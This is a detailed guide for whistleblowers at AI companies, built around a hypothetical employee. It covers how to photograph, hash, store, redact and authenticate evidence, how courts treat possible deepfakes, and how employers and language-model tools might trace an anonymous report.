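A picture of a document should include the file name, page number and any version number or "last edited" line. A picture of a spreadsheet should also include the name of the tab and the row and column headings, because without them a reader can't tell what a number like 31 refers to. If the company keeps several versions, Mara can then tell the investigator which one she saw without opening the others.

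Two pictures, one of the whole window and a closer one of the text, work better than a single picture that tries to show both. The whistleblower should keep the originals unaltered, even if one is crooked, and draw any arrows or boxes on a copy. She should also write down who took each picture, when, on which device and what it shows. If the case reaches court, she can testify that the pictures match what she saw, which nobody could do for an unsigned picture from an unknown account.

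A photograph of the whole screen gives more context, but it may also capture a colleague's medical message in the sidebar or dangerous answers from the trials. If Mara can't photograph the relevant lines without that material, she should describe them for her lawyer instead of taking the picture.

### What can expose the photographer

The details that help prove an image is genuine can also identify the person who took it. The most obvious is an account name or profile picture in the corner of the window. Notifications, browser bookmarks and the order of chats in a sidebar can also reveal who took the image, because they may differ on every employee's screen. A visible watermark can identify the person immediately.

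The photograph can also show things outside the document. The Tech Worker Handbook warns that a screen may reflect the photographer's face or objects in the room, and suggests photographing in a neutral place with a privacy screen that limits reflections. The handbook's page on evidence also mentions hands and marks on the monitor. A distinctive desk or the view from a window could also narrow down who took the photograph.

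The handbook recommends taking photographs with a small tablet with Wi-Fi turned off to keep location data out of them, but some tablets have satellite receivers that work without Wi-Fi. Turning off the camera's access to location before taking a picture is simpler, and also works on a phone. The photograph's metadata will still include the time and device model, which have to be removed separately.

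How much this matters depends on who will see the image. If Mara gives it only to her lawyer, her name on the screen does little harm and may help authenticate the picture. If she wants to stay anonymous, the lawyer can keep the complete original and decide whether anyone else needs even an edited copy. AIWI recommends planning for "plausible deniability", which means collecting evidence so that nobody can firmly tie it to the whistleblower. But a court will find a picture harder to accept if nobody can say who took it, and Mara would have to give up some deniability to vouch for it.

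### Where the published guides disagree

AIWI's toolkit gives conflicting advice about which device to use. It recommends that whistleblowers photograph documents with a personal phone they don't use for work, but a few lines later it advises them never to use personal devices tied to their identity to handle highly sensitive evidence. It also warns that a personal phone can link the evidence to the whistleblower if someone gets into the phone or the whistleblower forgets to remove the metadata.

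The Tech Worker Handbook also gives inconsistent advice. It recommends a personal mobile phone on one page, says an offline tablet is preferable on another, and on a third quotes advice to use a "pseudonymous digital device", meaning one not linked to the owner's real name.

These recommendations suit different people. Mara's own phone is probably adequate if she plans to report under her own name, only her lawyer will see the picture, and the phone has no work account or employer software. She should also check whether it uploads photographs automatically, particularly if her employer runs the cloud service. If she later sues, she may have to produce the original pictures, and the company may ask for an expert to examine the phone.

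If Mara needs to stay anonymous, a separate device keeps the picture away from her name, contacts and cloud accounts. But colleagues may notice a second device, and it doesn't stop the access log or a watermark from identifying her. For most people in her position, describing the document to the lawyer is safer than photographing it with either device.

The guides also disagree about email. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that scientists email notes to themselves to record the date. The Tech Worker Handbook quotes a warning to keep trade secrets and privileged material out of personal email. If Mara sent a note from her work account, the company would have a copy and might get an alert. She could instead write the note on paper and photograph it with her own phone. That would date the photo without using her employer's systems, though the phone's clock is not conclusive proof.

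The handbook also says that logging in through a shared account can help protect the person who gathers the information, but warns that this may pass the blame to others. Colleagues who share the account could be interrogated, suspended or dismissed for something they didn't do. Mara could also be breaking computer-misuse law, and on the same page Inman describes a client who faced criminal charges for stealing a boss's password. A shared login would weaken the evidence too, because Mara would have to explain why the log doesn't show her opening a document she says she saw.

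The handbook also describes sending a document to more people in the company, under the pretext of ordinary work, to spread suspicion. Every recipient could become a suspect, including people who are on work visas or have families to support. The company's mail system would record who sent the document and when, and if an investigator asked why, Mara would have to admit the plan or lie about it. Judges who asked how she handled a confidential document would learn that she had sent it to people who didn't need it. If the document described how a model helped with a biological weapon, sharing it would also have increased the danger she wanted to report.

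A 2011 book quoted on the handbook's note-taking page suggests a third idea, that workers can misfile or rename records the company is likely to destroy so that investigators can find them later. An employer could call that concealing or tampering with evidence, and the accusation would be hard to disprove. Moving a file may also make colleagues think somebody has deleted it. Mara's list for her lawyer already gives the file's name and location, so she doesn't need to move it.

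## Storing files and showing that they are unchanged

Suppose Mara's lawyer agrees to the photograph of the chat, and she takes it with her own phone on Monday 12 October. The metadata that helps show the picture is genuine also links it to her. If she removes it, she permanently loses part of her proof.

The usual solution is to keep two versions of an image. The original stays exactly as the phone saved it, preferably with the whistleblower's lawyer, and anyone else gets a copy with the metadata removed. AIWI advises insiders to strip metadata from images "before storing or sharing" them. That makes sense for the shared copy, but stripping the only copy would destroy evidence.

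Mara can also damage an original by accident. Messaging apps often shrink photos and remove their metadata, and some phones convert photos to another format when copying them to a computer. She should set the phone to keep originals, copy the file by cable, and keep the phone in case an expert needs to examine it.

A book quoted in the Tech Worker Handbook suggests that privilege may protect information stored with a lawyer from search and seizure. But giving a lawyer a picture of a company chat doesn't make the picture privileged, so Mara shouldn't count on that protection. She has a better reason to hand it over: she can't then lose it, and the company will find it harder to claim that she altered it. If she warns her lawyer that a file might include advice from the company's own lawyers, her lawyer can hire a separate "taint" attorney to screen it first.

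### A chain-of-custody record

A chain of custody records who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. A simple table is enough for one photograph. The last column gives the start of the file's hash, its short fingerprint. (The hashes here are invented.)

| Date and time | Who held it | What they did | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October, 6.40 pm | Mara | Photographed the chat with her own phone | Not yet computed |
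| 12 October, 8.15 pm | Mara | Copied the file to her own laptop by cable and computed its hash | 7c1e09ab |
| 14 October, 10.00 am | Mara, then her lawyer | Handed over a copy on an encrypted USB drive, and the lawyer computed the hash again | 7c1e09ab |
| 14 October, 11.30 am | Lawyer | Locked the drive in the office safe | 7c1e09ab |
| 20 October, 2.00 pm | Lawyer | Made a cleaned copy for a regulator and left the original alone | e45d2f80 (cleaned copy) |

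The cleaned copy has a different hash because it is a different file. Anyone who sees only the second hash can't match it to the original, so the lawyer needs the table to connect the two. The table also identifies Mara, so it should stay with the lawyer for as long as she wants to remain anonymous.

American judges often admit evidence despite a gap in the table and let the jury decide how much the gap matters. But Mara can fill in each row in a minute on the day, and she would struggle to reconstruct it a year later.

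### What a hash can show

The Tech Worker Handbook gives a sample hash that begins AAF4C61D, produced by running the word "hello" through SHA-1, an older hashing method. The table shows how the hash changes when one letter of the word changes, and compares SHA-1 with its replacement, SHA-256.

| Text | SHA-1 hash begins | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| hello | aaf4c61d | 2cf24dba |
| Hello | f7ff9e8b | 185f8db3 |

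Changing an h to a capital H changes the whole hash, and so does changing one pixel of a photograph. A full SHA-1 hash has 40 characters and a SHA-256 hash has 64, however large the file is. Renaming a file or copying it to another drive doesn't change its hash, but editing it or removing its metadata does.

SHA-256 is the better choice because SHA-1 is no longer safe against deliberate fraud. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody is publicly known to have done this with SHA-256. If Mara relied on SHA-1, the company could argue that she had prepared two versions of a file and swapped them. The argument would be far-fetched, since producing the two PDFs took enormous computing power, but she can easily avoid it by using SHA-256.

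Nobody can run a hash backwards to recover the file, but short text is easy to guess. Anyone who suspected that AAF4C61D came from a common English word could hash a dictionary and find "hello" in under a second. If Mara posted the hash of the sentence "The raw table showed 31 positives out of 100", a colleague who guessed the wording would have to try at most 101 numbers, even if she had used SHA-256.

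The handbook suggests posting a hash on a public website or on social media with no explanation. This could be a serious mistake if the hash is of an exact copy of a company file, because the company could hash its own files, find the match, and learn what the person who posted it had taken. Posting the hash of a photograph of a screen is safer in this respect because the company doesn't have the same file. Mara doesn't need to post the hash, since she can give it to her lawyer.

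If the hash that Mara gave her lawyer in October matches the file in court, the file hasn't changed since October. The match doesn't show that the file is authentic, because she could have forged a chat before computing its hash. It also doesn't prove that she had the file in October, because anyone can copy a hash from someone else. The handbook therefore overstates what a hash proves when it claims that one can prove someone had a file on a certain date, "thus verifying its authenticity".

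She can compute a hash without installing anything. On a Mac, she can run `shasum -a 256` followed by the file's name. On Windows, she can use the PowerShell command `Get-FileHash`, which uses SHA-256 by default. She should avoid websites that offer to hash a file, because some upload it.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp comes from an independent service called a time-stamping authority, whereas the date on a photograph comes from the phone's clock, which its owner can change. Mara's computer sends the authority the file's hash, but not the file. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. Later, anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key and hash the file again to see whether the hashes match.

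If the company fired Mara in November and then accused her of inventing her note of the 8 October meeting in revenge, a timestamp from the evening of the meeting would show that the note already existed. It wouldn't show that Owen said "Leave it alone". A timestamp also gives only the latest date on which someone could have made the file, so she should get one soon after the event.

European law presumes that the date on a "qualified" timestamp, from a provider on an official list, is accurate unless someone proves otherwise. American federal law has no such presumption, and a lawyer may need a witness to explain the system to the court. For most people in Mara's position, emailing the hash to their lawyer the same day is simpler. The lawyer's mail provider then has a dated record that Mara can't alter.

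### How courts authenticate digital records

Before an American jury can see Mara's photograph, the judge has to decide whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what she claims. This test comes from Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and California has a similar one. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Judge Jesse Furman, 2026) calls it a low standard. Mara could normally meet it by testifying that she took the picture and that it matches what she saw, though the jury could still disbelieve her.

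Under Rule 902(14), in force since 2017, a qualified person can copy the data from a phone or drive, compare the hashes and sign a certificate that they match. The other side gets written notice and a chance to object. If it has no good objection, the expert doesn't have to testify in court that the copy is accurate. The certificate doesn't prove that a chat shown in a copied photograph was real.

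A related rule, 902(13), lets a qualified person certify records that a computer makes automatically. Mara's lawyer might use it for the raw table's access log. Furman's report notes that the other side can still argue that certified output is unreliable. For example, the log's clock might be an hour wrong.

The company's own copy of the chat would be better evidence than any photograph. If the company hands over that copy in response to a legal demand, it will struggle to argue that the chat is fake. The hearsay rule is also less likely to exclude Owen's message than Mara's private notes, because a court will usually let her use a manager's statements about his own work against his employer.

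### The food-delivery whistleblower who didn't exist

A regulator or journalist doesn't have to apply the rules of evidence, but still has to decide whether a stranger's documents are real. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company accused it of giving drivers a "desperation score" and withholding well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot on X got more than 36 million views.

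In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, journalist Casey Newton describes contacting the Reddit poster. The poster sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats badge with the name hidden, then an 18-page technical paper with charts, formulas and a "Confidential" watermark on each page. Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first, and writes that in the past he would have found it credible largely because it would have taken so long to fake.

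Newton became suspicious when the poster couldn't name any current or former colleague who might help explain the paper. He then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which found a hidden watermark used in images made with Google's AI. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster ended the conversation. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company later pointed out mistakes in the paper, which conveniently supported every accusation in the original post. The engineer said real companies describe experiments in narrowly focused documents. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* adds that the badge read "Uber Eats" when it should have read "Uber". Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the accusations.

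A genuine whistleblower like Mara might hide her name, send a cropped picture and worry about being caught, much as the hoaxer did at first. She can't prove that she is genuine by sending more pages, since AI can now write them in minutes. She can be more convincing by giving the recipient a way to check her story without relying on her files, such as the location of the original record. If she won't give a journalist her name, her lawyer might be able to confirm, with her permission, that she works at the company.

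The watermark test worked only because the hoaxer had used Google's tools. A picture without that watermark could still be fake, so Mara shouldn't offer a clean result from an AI detector as proof that a picture is real. She also shouldn't let an AI tool sharpen a blurred photograph, because the tool may invent details and turn an unreadable number into a clear but wrong one. In 2024 a judge in Washington state refused to let a murder defendant use an AI-enhanced video as evidence.

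### What a screenshot needs beside it

Screenshots have always been easy to fake, and people now know that almost anyone can do it. Small details can still expose a forgery. Andrea Rossbach, who sued a New York hospital over sexual harassment and her firing, produced a picture that she said showed text messages from her supervisor on the screen of her old iPhone. An expert found that her model of phone could not display the design of an emoji in the picture. In 2021 the judge dismissed the whole case.

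Mara's picture is genuine, but she should expect the company to attack it and should plan her answers:

| What the company might argue | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| AI made the picture | The chat on the company's own system, or a colleague who read it |
| The chat was real, but Mara changed a word | The untouched original, and the hash her lawyer recorded on 14 October |
| She left out Owen's explanation | Overlapping pictures of the conversation, or the full thread from the company |
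| Someone else was using Owen's account | His later emails about the 13, and the account's login records |

The first row matters most. If the company calls the photograph a fake, Mara's lawyer can ask it to produce the real conversation. If the company has deleted the conversation, it will have to explain when and why. If its retention period is about to end, a letter asking it to preserve the conversation will help Mara more than a second photograph.

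### Proposed rules on AI-generated evidence

Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence. The committee has considered two changes that people often confuse. Proposed Rule 707 would cover evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial recognition match, when no expert witness presents it. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

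The other draft, Rule 901(c), is more relevant to Mara because it deals with suspected forgeries. A party who claimed that AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough at that stage, since an honest witness can be fooled. If the company produced that much evidence against her photograph, Mara would need some of the support in the table above just to get it admitted.

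The committee doesn't think the rule is needed yet. It relied partly on a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But judges can report only the disputes that reach them. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to an indictment. The public learned of the fabrication only when a court sentenced the informant, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination had caught it. Nobody has established that AI was involved, but the case shows how fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment without anyone disputing it.

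Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing rules already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made by AI (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question whether judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic media well enough for those rules to work (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Bellin's confidence seems more justified when the other side holds the original, as in Mara's case, than when a recording exists in only one place.

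By November 2026 the rulemakers were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Mara should therefore assume that the old, low standard applies, but collect enough supporting evidence to meet the higher one.

An honest whistleblower also has to worry about false claims of forgery. Good fakes make real evidence easier to deny, an effect lawyers call the "liar's dividend". Mara's employer could easily find staff to explain how convincing AI fakes can be. But Furman's report cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 case in which an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message. The defendant hadn't connected the demonstration to the messages in his own case. Canadian judges have received similar advice. *What the Canadian Judicial Council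 Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario court that accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected an unsupported claim that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

### Encryption, passphrases and backups

Mara now has a confidential picture at home, and if she leaves it unprotected, the company could accuse her of carelessness with its secrets. AIWI treats full-disk encryption as the minimum. Current iPhones and most Android phones encrypt their storage automatically. Macs have FileVault and many Windows computers have BitLocker, though Mara should check that they are on. Encryption protects the files on a lost or stolen laptop if it is switched off, but not if it was left unlocked.

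AIWI suggests protecting the evidence with a second layer of encryption, such as an encrypted file made with the free program VeraCrypt or a USB drive with built-in encryption. This keeps the evidence locked while the whistleblower uses the laptop for other things, but it requires a strong passphrase.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation publishes a list of 7,776 words for making passphrases with dice, using five rolls to choose each word. Four words give about 3.7 quadrillion possible passphrases, and an attacker who could try a trillion a second would get through them all in about an hour. Six words would take the same attacker about 7,000 years. Good encryption software slows each guess, so the real times would be longer. These estimates hold only if the dice choose the words, since people tend to pick song lyrics and pets' names.

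If Mara forgets the passphrase, nobody can recover the file. She can write the passphrase on paper and keep the paper away from the drive. She should also keep at least two encrypted copies in different places, one with her lawyer, and try opening each one. Anyone who got hold of an unencrypted backup could read the file without the passphrase.

Mara should turn off automatic cloud copying before she takes the picture, because it can create a backup she doesn't want. A phone may upload each photograph within seconds, and Windows may copy everything on the desktop to Microsoft's OneDrive. These services also make poor backups, because deleting a picture on the phone usually deletes it from the cloud too. Some replace the full-size picture on the phone with a smaller one to save space. AIWI would use cloud storage for evidence only if absolutely necessary, and only if the whistleblower has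 set up the encryption.

If the picture has already been uploaded to the cloud, Mara should stop further uploads and ask her lawyer what to do. Deleting the picture in a hurry could remove the original and look like an attempt to hide it.

### Cleaning a copy before sharing it

Before sharing a copy, the lawyer should first ask what the recipient needs. A regulator might need the date of the chat but not the model of Mara's phone. Windows File Explorer and the Preview program on a Mac can remove some metadata, and AIWI recommends ExifTool or MAT2 to remove it more thoroughly. All four run on the user's own computer. Afterwards, someone should check the copy's properties for any remaining metadata. Removing metadata won't remove marks that a company has hidden in the text or image itself.

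For PDFs, AIWI also suggests two online services, PDF24 Tools and Smallpdf, but Mara shouldn't use an online service for evidence. To clean a document with one, she may have to upload all of it, including its metadata, to a company that owes her no duty as a client. Even if the service deletes the file an hour later, she will have disclosed it to someone who is neither her lawyer nor a government official, and the trade-secret immunity may not cover that. The same goes for online converters, image sharpeners and chatbots that offer to redact a document.

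Dangerzone, a safer tool from the same toolkit, runs on the user's own computer. AIWI recommends it for opening risky downloads. It turns each page into a picture and builds a new PDF from the pictures, which also removes most hidden data. It doesn't hide anything visible on the page.

People often fail to fully remove information when they redact a document. In 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a PDF with black bars over parts of the text. Reporters recovered the hidden words by copying them into another document. The Tech Worker Handbook explains that a box drawn in a PDF can sit on a separate layer, with the text still underneath. It recommends exporting each page as a JPEG, which has no layers, and drawing the boxes on the image.

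This works if the boxes are solid black. A phone's highlighter pen may leave the words faintly visible, and software can sometimes reconstruct blurred or pixelated text. Marker pen on paper can fail too. In 2023, Sony gave a court documents redacted this way, and readers could make out confidential budgets in the scans. That same year, researchers found that the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones had left some of the cropped-out image recoverable from the saved file.

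Even a properly applied redaction box can reveal a name by its width. If Mara hides one of six colleagues' names and only "Ines Baptista" fits the space, any reader on the team will know who it is. She can cover the whole line instead. For a short document, it may be safer to type out the relevant sentence and tell the recipient that her lawyer has the original.

Mara's lawyer should label the shared copy as redacted and keep a list of what it leaves out. Otherwise a reader might think Mara had removed Owen's explanation to make him look worse.

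### Keeping evidence that hurts the case

Suppose Mara finds an old email on her phone in which Ines explains that the team had agreed on the new scoring rule before the trials began. The email would badly weaken Mara's accusation. Once she expects a lawsuit, she has a duty to preserve it, along with the angry message she sent a friend about Owen and the picture that helps her, because all three are relevant evidence.

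Deleting them probably wouldn't work anyway. Ines, the friend and the company's mail system may all have copies. If the company found the email and learned that Mara had deleted her copy, its lawyers could use the deletion to attack everything else she had said. Destroying or altering a record to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the law can apply before the investigation has started.

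Mara shouldn't edit any relevant file she keeps, just as she shouldn't change old notes or original pictures. She shouldn't even rename a file to make it look tidier. She should turn off disappearing messages and anything else that automatically deletes relevant files, and she shouldn't trade in her phone.

She can still delete holiday photographs from her own phone when it runs out of space, if they have nothing to do with the case. If she isn't sure, she should ask her lawyer first. If she has already deleted something relevant, she should tell her lawyer at once, because it may still be in a backup or in the phone's recently deleted folder, which many phones empty after about 30 days.

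## Judging whether an anonymous report can be traced

Even if Mara sends an anonymous report through Tor from a laptop her employer has never touched, the company may still work out that she wrote it, because few people know the facts in it. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives an invented example in which an employee of a paint company reports that the head of the group poured a toxin into a sink after "our group meeting" on a certain Tuesday. The report names nobody, but the word "our" limits the possible writers to the group's five members. If only one of them stayed behind after the meeting, the report identifies her.

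### Counting the possible authors

Suppose Mara's company has 3,000 employees, and her report quotes both the draft safety report and a remark from a meeting about it. If the company sees her wording, it can narrow the possible authors to five people. Its permissions list shows that 400 employees could open the draft. The access log shows that 60 of them opened it in the past month, and the calendar shows that five of those 60 attended the meeting.

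Bits measure how much each step narrows the group. One bit halves it, two bits cut it to a quarter, and in general a step gives log₂(people before ÷ people after) bits.

| What the company checks | People left | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could open the draft | 400 | log₂(3,000 ÷ 400) | 2.91 |
| Who opened it in the past month | 60 | log₂(400 ÷ 60) | 2.74 |
| Who attended the meeting | 5 | log₂(60 ÷ 5) | 3.58 |

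The three steps give 9.23 bits. Picking one person out of 3,000 takes 11.55, so the company is 2.32 bits short and still has five suspects. The meeting narrows the group most, cutting it to a twelfth of its size.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose eight people attended the meeting, and three of them hadn't opened the draft. If Mara quoted only the meeting, the company could narrow 3,000 people to eight in one step of 8.55 bits. Leaving out the draft would therefore add only three possible authors, compared with 55 for leaving out the meeting. If the regulator needs to know about the meeting, she can ask it not to repeat that detail to the company.

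This arithmetic assumes that all five people are equally likely to be the source. If Mara was the only person who objected at the meeting, a manager would suspect her first. The company's list of five could also be incomplete, because someone at the meeting may have described it to a colleague, and no log would show that conversation. Staufer and colleagues also warn that an employer who can't identify the source might dismiss the whole group.

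Mara's problem is harder than this example. Only six of the company's 3,000 people saw the raw result, so the number 31 alone provides almost nine bits of identifying information.

### Leak searches with a language model

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI uses a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The tool would automate much of the work of finding a quotation's source, which investigators used to do by hand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal*, the security team gives the tool news articles about the company's internal affairs, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The reporter, Palazzolo, adds in *to catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* that the tool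 compares articles with access logs.

The story rests on one unnamed source, and the tool is not known to have identified anyone. The Decoder speculates that it could be an internal AI agent that OpenAI engineers had described, which draws on Slack messages and company documents.

If the report is accurate, the tool does the first two steps of the arithmetic. It lists people who could have known something, most of whom will have told nobody. The main change is that investigating a leak takes fewer resources, so a company that once investigated only its worst leaks could now check every article. Any frontier AI company has the model and the data to build a similar tool. Mara should assume that her employer can find the source of any fact that appears in only one file.

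### Recognising an author from the text

An employer could also try to identify Mara from her writing style and what she seems to know. Researchers have published tests of this in several settings, but none in a workplace investigation.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 people who had posted a lot online. All were users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%). When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

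Another test matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts in four stages. A language model extracted personal details from the posts, a search found the most similar accounts, a second model chose among them, and the system gave an answer only if its confidence score was high enough. At the same 90% precision, the system found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

These results apply most directly to a worker who has posted about the industry under a pseudonym for years, and less to a single report, because the system needs a lot of material. When the researchers linked people's comments across film forums, they correctly matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. They acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.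 But an employer would have only 3,000 people to search, and internal records that the researchers lacked.

One of their smaller tests is closer to Mara's situation. Anthropic had published interviews with scientists about how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. The agent appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. A safety researcher who says in an anonymous report which experiment she designed takes a similar risk.

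A single text can be enough to identify its author if they have published widely. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. This should worry researchers at frontier labs, many of whom publish papers and write reviews like these.

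The method works far less well on unknown writers. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it had rated as unknown to it. An engineer or contractor who has never published anything is therefore much safer from this kind of guess, at least when the model has no samples of their writing.

The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a less formal test, described in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It couldn't identify her friends who publish little, but when she gave it one friend's messages from a chat group, it guessed two other members of the group. A company that tried this on Mara's report might accuse Ines instead. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that another journalist, Tom Chivers, got the same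 result with part of his 2019 book. His test is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book in training.

### What changes when the employer has a list of suspects

Mara's employer has years of her messages to compare with an anonymous report, so it doesn't need a model that already knows her writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test in which a model chose the right author from ten about 85% of the time. The texts were film reviews and blog posts, which probably differ more from author to author than reports by colleagues on the same project.

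In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to match reviews of scientific papers to the reviewers' own papers. There was a median of 414 candidates from the same broad field, close to the 400 people who could open the draft. Their system put the right paper in its top ten for 63% of reviews, compared with 5% by chance.

The researchers also measured the evidence in bits. The reviewer's apparent expertise and vocabulary gave 1.12 bits, and writing style gave 0.43. Together, these are less than half of what the company learned from the meeting. But these figures may understate the danger, because a stronger language model ranked the right paper first for 56% of reviews. The reviewers had signed their reviews on the original website, so they had no reason to disguise their style.

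The closest evidence on the last step, narrowing five people to one, comes from *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026). Gloire and Mitra gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. It chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would. They compare this with 11% for human researchers, but guessing would have given 20%, so the human result is a poor guide to how well Mara's colleagues would do.

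The model did worse when the five candidates worked on closely related subjects, as the people at Mara's meeting do. With an accuracy of 42%, it was also wrong more often than right, so its answer is a poor basis for accusing anyone. But a manager who already suspected Mara might treat that answer as confirmation.

### What rewriting can hide

Staufer and colleagues built a tool for rewriting whistleblowers' reports. It highlights words that might identify the author, such as names, dates, pronouns and unusual spellings, and lets the whistleblower adjust the risk level of each. It then deletes the riskiest words or makes them vaguer, and a language model turns the result into neutral prose.

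In a test on film reviews by 62 people, software that had attributed 98.81% of the original reviews to the right author managed only 31.22% after the tool rewrote them. That is a large drop, but random guessing would have been right less than 2% of the time. The tool preserved up to 73% of the original meaning by one measure, but only with settings that protected the author less.

Rewriting can also damage a report. When the researchers ran the tool on 127 court cases, about a fifth of the rewrites added dates that weren't in the original, and almost 5% added people's names. In testimony from a real tax whistleblower, the tool replaced the name of the office that had made the disputed decision with the words "proper noun". If it added a false date to Mara's report, the company could use the mistake to discredit the rest. A rewrite can also be too vague for anyone to investigate. In the paint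 example, the safest version says only that somebody poured a liquid into something on some date.

Newer tools hide style better. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a method that profiles the author's writing habits and then rewrites the text to remove them. It cut an authorship-attribution score from 66 to 26, while ordinary paraphrasing cut it only to 53. But changing a text's style does not hide the facts in it. When Wang and Luo had an AI heavily rewrite the reviews, the information from style fell from 0.43 bits to 0.17, but the information from content barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. Their system still put the right paper in its top ten half the time.

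Deleting the sentence about the meeting would therefore protect Mara more than having software rewrite the whole report. To hide her writing style as well, she could ask her lawyer to write the report. She then wouldn't have to give the text to a chatbot, and the lawyer could ask her about anything unclear.

### Altered copies and printer marks

A company can also make each copy of a document slightly different, by changing a word, a comma or the spacing, and record who received which version. If a copy or an exact quotation later appears in public, the company can look up the recipient. Nine places with two possible wordings each give 512 combinations, enough to give each of the 400 people who could open the draft a different version. In 2022 Elon Musk said that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had different patterns of single and double spaces between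 sentences.

Many colour laser printers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible to the naked eye, that can encode the printer's serial number and the date and time.

Print records and email contact helped investigators identify Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), though people often blame these dots for her arrest. In May 2017 she printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The site's journalists gave the government a copy while checking that the report was genuine. The copy appeared to be creased, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out of a secure building. The NSA found that six people had printed the report, and that only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the site. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, and in 2018 a judge sentenced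 her to 63 months in prison.

After The Intercept published the report, outside researchers found yellow dots on the pages and read the date and printer number from them. But the FBI did not mention the dots in its affidavit explaining how it identified Winner. It used the print log to narrow the suspects to six, then singled her out using the emails, which had nothing to do with the report.

Winner's case shows that a recipient can expose a source by trying to verify a document, though it is not a model for a lawful disclosure. Before giving anyone a copy, Mara's lawyer should ask whether the recipient intends to show it to the company. Mara can't tell by looking whether a document is marked, which is another reason to tell an investigator where the company keeps the original instead of supplying a copy.

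### Choosing between a named, confidential and anonymous report

In a named report, the whistleblower lets the employer know who she is. In a confidential one, the recipient knows her name but agrees not to pass it on. In an anonymous one, even the recipient doesn't know her name.

A named report is the easiest to investigate, because an investigator can interview the whistleblower and judge whether to believe her. It also creates the best record for a retaliation claim. If Mara signs an internal complaint in October and the company dismisses her in November, the company can't plausibly deny knowing about the complaint. But she is exposed from the day she sends it, and her career may not recover even if she wins a claim two years later.

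A confidential report lets an investigator question the whistleblower without telling her employer who she is. How well this works depends on the recipient. The EU Whistleblower Directive forbids recipients from revealing her identity to anyone except authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it for an investigation or court case. A regulator may eventually need her as a witness, so her lawyer should ask at the start when it might have to disclose her name. Even if the recipient keeps her name confidential, the facts in the report could still lead the company to her.

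Anonymous reports make it hardest to identify and punish the whistleblower. They are also the hardest to follow up, though a two-way mailbox lets the recipient ask questions. Recipients may reasonably doubt them, especially now that anyone can generate a convincing fake of an internal document. Mark MacGann, who leaked the Uber Files to the *Guardian* and later named himself as the source, told a GIJN webinar that anonymous whistleblowers need better technical ways to have their leaks verified.

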